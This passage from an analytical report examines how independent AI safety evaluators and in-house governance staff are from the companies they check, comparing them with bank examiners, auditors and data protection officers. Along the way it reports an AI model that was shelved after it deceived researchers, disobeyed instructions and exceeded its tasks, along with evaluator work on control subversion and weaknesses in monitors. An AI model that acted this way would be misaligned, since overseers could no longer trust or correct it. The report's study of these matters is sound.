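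Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two set up a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter would forbid. A limit on income from one client wouldn't prevent it, because even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the client could matter far more to the people who run the account than to the firm, as with Enron and Arthur Andersen.

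Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. METR, which takes no fees from Anthropic, has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, which has the closest business ties to the company. This at least limits how much outsiders have to rely on Accenture's word.

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

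Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo are working inside OpenAI. They are investigating whether models try to subvert human control. The four steps examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

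Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. That rule might well discourage employees from telling Apollo about safety problems.

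METR has agreed to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did and choose its own lines of inquiry, but only within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

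Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce is unusually frank about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. It also approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

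Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining shows some independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

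Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It already plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

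### The terms against the five kinds of independence

The table covers four of the five things an auditor might control: income, access, scope and method, and publication. The text below covers the fifth, a future career.

| Evaluator and host | Money and business ties | Access | Scope and method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fees; free use of models | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Broad: models, incidents and company practices | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may criticise |
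| Accenture at Anthropic | Business partner; large joint investment | Less than METR's | Tests of models and safeguards | More limited than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Non-profit | Less than METR's | Biological risks | More limited than METR's |
| METR at OpenAI | No fees; free use of models | Records and saved versions from one training run | METR sets its priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
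| Apollo at OpenAI | Earlier joint research | Selected models and data; pre-approved employees | Four claims about subversion | Two reports; employees' information needs confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fees; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI's alignment tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Reported takeover target | Inner workings of models | Help with monitoring and debugging training | Some findings, after OpenAI's researchers |

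METR and Transluce do best on income, because neither takes a fee. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest on access, but every evaluator in the table depends on the host's continuing consent. Embedding may increase this dependence, and so raise L in the previous section's calculation, because an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a view of unreleased models has more to lose than one who gets two weeks of testing.

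OpenAI's evaluators have the least control over scope. METR can follow its own ideas within a training run, but it can't switch to another run that looks more worrying. The limits on what Transluce can publish are the most troubling. It may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, even though the case for embedding rests largely on the dangers of unreleased models. The board's committee will see those results, so someone other than the managers will know about them, but the public won't.

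None of these terms removes the attraction of a job at the host company. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". How much they help will depend on how long the periods last and whether the protocols also rule out job talks during the assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independent evaluations, overlooks pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works for the company and offers him a job mid-evaluation at four times his salary. He adds that no such standard can stop a company from using future access to put pressure on evaluators.

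### Friends and funders

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the most thorough attack on METR's independence four days after Amodei's essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. It starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to step aside, and suspects that accountants' rules would often require METR to do the same.

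METR deserves credit for disclosing these friendships, but disclosing them doesn't weaken them. The experiments in the previous section found bias among strangers who had only read which side they were on, so friendship could plausibly cause more bias. Embedding evaluators in a company also creates new friendships. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, which is probably the best way for the team to get candid information but is also likely to make them reluctant to embarrass Anthropic's staff.

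The main defence is that the field is so small that banning every social tie might leave no competent evaluators. METR could instead keep staff with close ties to a company off the team that assesses it. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This should be manageable for an organisation of about 35 people, and outsiders would learn far more from it than from a general statement that ties exist.

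Gyges also questions METR's funding. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units companies use to bill for their models, which Gyges says are worth millions of dollars. The access that comes with the tokens is probably a bigger problem than the tokens themselves. METR has about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it could pay for extensive use of public models, but it can't buy the right to examine an unreleased one.

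Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder in this area, and Gyges says its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

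If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh, which is around the level where people in other fields start to worry about reliance on one client. But the tie is much weaker than a client's. METR names more than a dozen other funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a donor with an indirect interest in Anthropic may also sincerely want a strict evaluator. The overlap still matters for independence in appearance, because an outsider who knew about it would have some reason for doubt even if it never affected METR's reports.

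### What METR has published about its hosts

METR's record of criticising AI companies is the best evidence about its independence in fact. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI doing AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research at an earlier stage.

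Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI acted similarly. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August, and in October it reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month. So far, METR hasn't lost access to either company for criticising it publicly.

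This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Both companies had just promised to let evaluators in, and Amodei had named METR as an example, so excluding it would have been embarrassing. METR had also criticised an argument and found flaws that engineers could fix. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a company should delay a profitable launch. Readers of published criticism also can't tell what an evaluator noticed and left out.

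*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was METR's first major report on Anthropic after the October announcement. NPR reports that it raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but the report doesn't clearly test METR's independence, because a finding that Anthropic's AI greatly speeds up research may both alarm safety researchers and impress investors.

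### Access without evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. It said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

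Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the companies' promises of access lead to useful results. The November report shows why this matters, because METR saw a great deal but readers can't check most of the best evidence for its conclusions. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes readers' lack of access more serious, since another expert might have interpreted it differently.

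Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the case for publishing evidence six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. If evaluators routinely publish their methods and evidence, other people can tell which of them are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. Publishing evidence raises p, the chance that somebody discovers an evaluator's silence, while heavy redaction lowers it.

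Publishing a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. A company could cite this risk honestly when it redacts a report, or as an excuse to hide something else, and outsiders can't tell which. METR's right to criticise redactions helps, because its staff have seen the redacted text. A second evaluator with the same access would help more, because readers could then compare two judgements of the same evidence.

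The terms of publication have nevertheless improved since the spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. Anthropic's October terms allow information to be published unless it falls into a forbidden category. If Anthropic keeps to those terms in future reports, METR will no longer need permission for each disclosure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise.

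Evaluators disagree on what evidence to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Cotra thinks most of those claims are still too vague for this, and wants evaluators to investigate the big questions directly. Apollo's approach gives clearer results and suits a short assignment, but because the company writes the claims, evaluators may never consider a danger it hasn't addressed.

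### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside the largest banks. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Bank examiners have far more legal power than METR. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) may inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can fine a bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice and remove its executives. Banks help fund this work through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. A senior examiner must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently overseen. If METR finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can tell the company and the public, but it has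 no legal power to make the company act.

METR publishes its conclusions, which gives its evaluators one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' reports are confidential by law, so outsiders rarely learn what they found or missed, and a lenient examiner can go unnoticed for years.

Gyges's objection about numbers is less convincing. METR has only six people at Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees, but bank examiners are spread thinly too. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, which employed around 260,000 people, or one examiner for every 4,000 employees. At that ratio, six people would cover a company of 24,000. But the bank's experience doesn't show that this ratio is enough. That year a group of its traders in London lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from the OCC and that the OCC had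 failed to follow up on warning signs.

There is also evidence that resident examiners can become too close to their banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She said the Fed had fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

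These accounts come from a few people at one institution, and broader studies give a more mixed picture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compares federal and state examiners who were required to take turns inspecting the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. But the researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the states' leniency. The leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. Most of these banks were too small to have resident examiners, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of friendships formed on site.

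In another study, David Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks mainly rewarded lenient regulators with jobs, one would expect the opposite. Banks may want people who understand the rules when breaking them is expensive. AI companies could likewise prefer to hire evaluators known for finding serious problems, which would give an ambitious evaluator a reason to be thorough.

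The banking evidence suggests that legal powers remove examiners' fear of losing access but don't stop them from coming to see things as the bank does. METR would be more secure with a legal right to stay than with an invitation that companies can revoke. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence, and some members of Congress want to put government evaluators inside AI companies. Either plan could make evaluators harder to remove, but they would still share an office with the people they assess.

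## Governance staff and red teamers on the company payroll

AI companies have a few embedded evaluators, but their own staff do most of the checking. A governance officer or internal red teamer is paid entirely by the company being checked, so no employee could meet a rule limiting the share of income that comes from one client. But an employer has several separate powers over the staff who check it. It can decide what they examine and for how long, keep their findings from other people, ignore those findings, and dismiss whoever produced them. A law or company rule can remove one of these powers even while the company keeps paying their salaries.

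### What governance staff say about their work

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most led teams and had job descriptions that included responsibility for ethics. Nearly all said their jobs existed because of outside pressure after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They had no established procedures to follow, and many struggled to say where their job belonged in the company.

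The researchers argued that these "ethics owners" worked within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers are the best judges of a problem, that the problem has a technical solution, and that a company can't afford to do what the market won't reward. A research leader told them that staff would skip an ethics process they saw as a roadblock, because nobody made them follow it. Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot of money. This argument depends on the risk of a scandal, so it is weak when a product would harm people who are unlikely to be heard.

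For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers' coworkers were usually friendly, but the ethics workers generally couldn't order changes to a product before launch, so they had to persuade product managers who had deadlines to meet. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

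Managers also wanted numbers. An intern had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful platform feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Another interviewee, who had started his former employer's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

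Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed people under the tightest restrictions. Even those who agree to talk can be easy to identify. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), another interview study, gives job titles and locations only in general terms because the field is so small.

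Conditions have improved since then in some respects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on one motivated employee. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist posts and regular procedures, and for some staff good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. Specialist posts are often insecure, and product teams' deadlines may leave time for only a superficial test.

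So the work seems to have become more professional without its practitioners gaining much power. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and interviewers usually ask about obstacles, so the count doesn't show how severe the problem is or how often a company launched something harmful as a result. But five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

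### Red teaming as a job

Red teamers range from salaried specialists to unpaid volunteers. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that staff red teamers have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Companies also use short-term workers. In one early project, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoke a chatbot into behaving badly and then judge how harmful its answers were. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Companies sometimes offer such experts prestige, free use of models or the prospect of a job in return. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, over 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models.

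The company controls most of the conditions of this work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the main decisions in one of its external campaigns, which are what to test, who should test it, which models they may use and what form their reports should take. OpenAI pays members of its outside red teaming network for each project, but warns them that projects often involve non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Testers can therefore choose their methods of attack, but they can't widen the scope of the testing or warn the public. A professor who isn't invited back loses a little income, while a contractor who lives on this work could lose most of theirs. L in the earlier calculation is therefore much larger for the contractor, even if both have signed the same agreement.

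Red teamers may also spend hours reading or viewing violent and sexual material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) explains that insecure contracts and limited health benefits make it harder to protect their mental health, and that non-disclosure agreements may keep them from discussing their experiences. These conditions also make it harder for a tester to argue with a client about a report.

The most detailed accounts of pressure on red teamers come from China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or were closely involved in it. The red teaming usually began after engineers had built the software, when fixing a basic flaw would be expensive. One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another contractor's team broke into a weather prediction system and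 paused its sensors. Leaders ordered the team to halt the attacks, although the defenders could not fix the flaw.

The red teamers often had little status to resist. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. At another company, managers gradually assigned the testing of pornographic output to women because they thought women were less likely to quit. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably go after the worst.

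More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and some of their work was checking for terms that the Chinese government restricts. Their situation may therefore differ a lot from that of specialists at Anthropic or OpenAI. But late testing creates the same conflict in any country, and Ali and colleagues found that American product teams also tended to consult ethics staff just before a launch. Little is known about how often managers interfere at the largest developers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews partly because confidentiality makes it hard to observe red teamers at work.

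### Teams dissolved, and a release stopped

Several companies have closed the teams that were supposed to question their products. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team that studied harm from its algorithms. Microsoft cut its "ethics and society" team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, then laid off the rest in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set company rules, but lost a team that had helped designers apply them.

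In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. The same month, journalists revealed that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

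Managers can also weaken a team's work without closing the team. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

None of this proves that a company punished people for their findings. Technology companies reorganise often, and some of the staff moved to other safety work. But an employer that dislikes a team's conclusions can close the team and cite business reasons.

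Internal findings have stopped at least one recent release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't met its safety bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch of a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help.

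Still, conditions favoured the testers. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong model to sell. An assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the safety and business arguments were much the same. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the attack independently. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the attack. Korbak says OpenAI told him he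 was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The three wrote in a joint letter that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak, an effect that doesn't depend on whose account is right. If other employees think they could be fired for talking frankly to an evaluator, METR will learn less from them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

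### Protections that don't rely on goodwill

Four existing arrangements each take a different power away from the employer.

| Protection | Power it takes away | Power the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board | Managers can't keep findings from the directors | The directors can still ignore them |
| Data protection officer rules | The company can't dictate the officer's conclusions or punish the officer for doing the job | It can reject the advice |
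| "Effective challenge" in banks | Developers can't approve their own models or control their reviewers | Senior managers can still press for a quick approval |
| AI whistleblower law | The company can't forbid or punish certain disclosures | It can still launch the product, unless an authority steps in |

Professional standards for internal auditors call for the board to approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal, so that an angry manager can't easily dismiss the person who found a problem. An AI company could treat its head of safety the same way. But the board is still part of the company and may be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

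Data protection officers have the strongest legal position of any common in-house checker. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, a company can't tell its officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

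The GDPR protects data protection officers only against dismissal for doing their job, but German law requires a serious reason for dismissing them at all. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer, saying that it was outsourcing the role in a reorganisation. The European Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2022, holding that countries may add such protection as long as it doesn't force a company to keep an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the work. In countries without a similar rule, an officer could still lose the job in a genuine reorganisation. Reorganisations ended or shrank several of the AI teams described above, so a rule modelled only on Article 38 might not have saved them.

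In a second case, about the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, the court ruled in 2023 that a data protection officer can't hold another post that involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a company from making the head of a product its safety reviewer. It would also cause trouble for the many companies where governance is only part of someone's job. The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to appoint a protected officer of this kind.

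Banks have long used mathematical models to set prices and estimate risk. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need to be competent enough to find faults, separate enough from the developers to want to find them, and influential enough to make the bank act. Examiners could check whether a bank had such a system, which gave managers a reason to take it seriously.

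Formal separation doesn't always protect in-house reviewers from deadlines, the pressure AI governance staff complain about most. In January 2012, the London unit behind JPMorgan Chase's huge trading loss that year wanted a new model for measuring its risk. The bank's separate model review group approved it despite known flaws, including a process that relied on copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. The new model cut the unit's measured risk by about half. The bank's own inquiry later found that the unit had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

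Whistleblower laws help when a company has heard a warning and ignored it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI safety staff since January 2026. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate, and it can't retaliate against them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with directors and senior officers at least quarterly.

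The law has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't protect a contract red teamer or an engineer on another team. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of other illegal conduct, but not reports of products that are harmful but legal.

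Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on SB 53's list of recipients either, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a danger has less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if the company invited the evaluator in. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in other ways, covering contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

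All four protections reduce L, the loss from delivering bad news, but don't eliminate it. A fired employee who wins in court may get compensation years later and still struggle to find work in a field with only a few large employers.

### Refusing as a professional

AI workers have sometimes resisted their employers' demands, as Freidson hoped professionals would. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

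The protesters had a strong sense of what engineers should and shouldn't build, but they also had numbers and scarce skills, which a single governance officer objecting to a launch lacks. Google also kept control of the principles it had written, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons without needing any professional body's consent.

Employers also influence the everyday standards of their staff. The ethics worker who spoke only of better products had adopted her colleagues' language because it worked, and she may have adopted some of their priorities too. When a company makes documentation a performance target, a well-documented launch starts to look like good professional work, even if someone should have stopped it. Metcalf and colleagues worried that routine procedures would give the impression that a company had "done" ethics. Staff can care a great deal about safety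 and still learn from their employer what a reasonable safety officer would object to.

A professional identity can therefore give employees a motive to refuse, but little protection when they do. In the dispute over his dismissal, Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, while OpenAI says that he and his colleagues broke its rules on information. A licensed engineer outside the industrial exemption could at least point to a code that the employer didn't write and a licensing board that the employer doesn't control. AI safety staff have no equivalent, so OpenAI both dismissed Korbak and decided whether he had behaved professionally.

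## Certificates, registration and licences

When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, no outside body could rule on whether he had behaved professionally. One remedy is to give people who check AI systems a credential that their employers and clients don't control. Several organisations already sell such credentials, but their legal force varies a lot.

A certificate is a private body's statement that a person or firm has met its requirements, and anybody may do the same work without one. Registration puts a name on an official list and needn't involve a test; California will require it of some AI auditors. A licence is legal permission to do the work. The holder gets it after a test of competence and can lose it. All the credentials for individuals described below are certificates. The closest thing to a licence is "notified body" status under the EU's AI Act, which only organisations can hold.

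### Certificates for individuals

The privacy association IAPP issues the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which has no entry requirements, according to IAPP's *AIGP body of knowledge* (2024). The three-hour exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, and how to govern its development and use. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. In one of its sample questions, candidates pick the main purpose of an AI impact assessment from options that include identifying the system's potential benefits and harms and working out how much computing power it needs. The exam includes case studies but no essays, so candidates do not have to write up or defend a finding.

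Holders promise to act with courtesy, honesty and integrity, and to take on only work they are competent to do. The code of conduct in the IAPP's candidate handbook (2025) has no rule on conflicts of interest. The IAPP can revoke a certificate for misconduct, but the offences that the handbook describes in detail are cheating in the exam, lying on the application and misusing the certificate's name or logo. An American standards body has accredited four of the IAPP's privacy certificates. It had not accredited the AIGP when the handbook took effect in September 2025, though the IAPP says it follows the same procedures.

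ISACA, the association for IT auditors, restricts its AI audit certificate to people who already hold a qualification in auditing or accounting. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists the accepted qualifications, including its own certificate for information systems auditors and accountancy titles from countries such as the United States, Japan and Nigeria. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* shows that only 21% of the 90 questions, or about 19, are about audit tools and techniques. The rest cover AI operations, governance and risk, which makes sense for candidates who already know how to audit. Candidates must also follow ISACA's code of ethics, but an American accountant who compromises their professional judgement has much more to fear from the state accountancy board.

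ForHumanity, a non-profit founded in 2016, has a more ambitious scheme. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) sets rules for both auditing firms and individual auditors. Individuals must take a foundation course and at least one specialist course, such as one on the EU's AI Act or New York's hiring audits, and pass supervised exams. A firm may not advise a company and audit it within the same 12 months, or accept anything from an auditee beyond reasonable audit fees. Advisers and auditors may not keep sending clients to each other. ForHumanity also chooses some of each firm's audit reports and working papers to inspect.

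ForHumanity's audit criteria are pass or fail, which should leave less room for the unintended bias that vague standards allow. However, some criteria are only recommendations, and a company can satisfy these by documenting why it accepts the risk of not following them.

ForHumanity calls its agreements with auditing firms licences, but they only permit the firms to use its criteria commercially. A firm that lost its licence could still audit AI under different criteria. Some commercial auditors use the scheme. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* says that the company's auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York's hiring audits and follow its code of ethics.

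Red-team certificates test skill more directly. The security training company OffSec ends its course with a 24-hour practical exam, which *Introducing OSAI* describes as suitable for experienced security staff. A competitor, Hack The Box, launched its own certificate in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). Passing a practical exam is good evidence that someone can break an AI system, but it doesn't show how they would react if a client asked them to leave a weakness out of the report.

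### Standards for companies and their certifiers

Companies can get certificates too. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses risks. A company that meets the standard has a system for managing AI, but one of its models could still be dangerous.

People can easily assume a certificate covers more than it does. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, give the example of Rana Plaza, the factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had done an audit there under a code of conduct that didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound.

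ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that these requirements add to the general rules for certifying management systems, partly because this is a new market. The standard (ISO, 2025) has clauses on impartiality, conflicts of interest and staff competence, and a compulsory annex on audit time. The annex could matter quite a lot because an auditor competing on price can save money by spending fewer days with the client.

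National accreditation bodies can approve certifiers and later withdraw this approval. But a certifier can operate without it, and a customer who sees a certificate on a company's website may not know whether the certifier is accredited.

### The EU's notified bodies

Under the AI Act, developers of some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell the system in the EU. A national authority assesses and designates each notified body, and can suspend or withdraw the designation. The body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't help to design, market or use high-risk AI systems, and it can't sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement.

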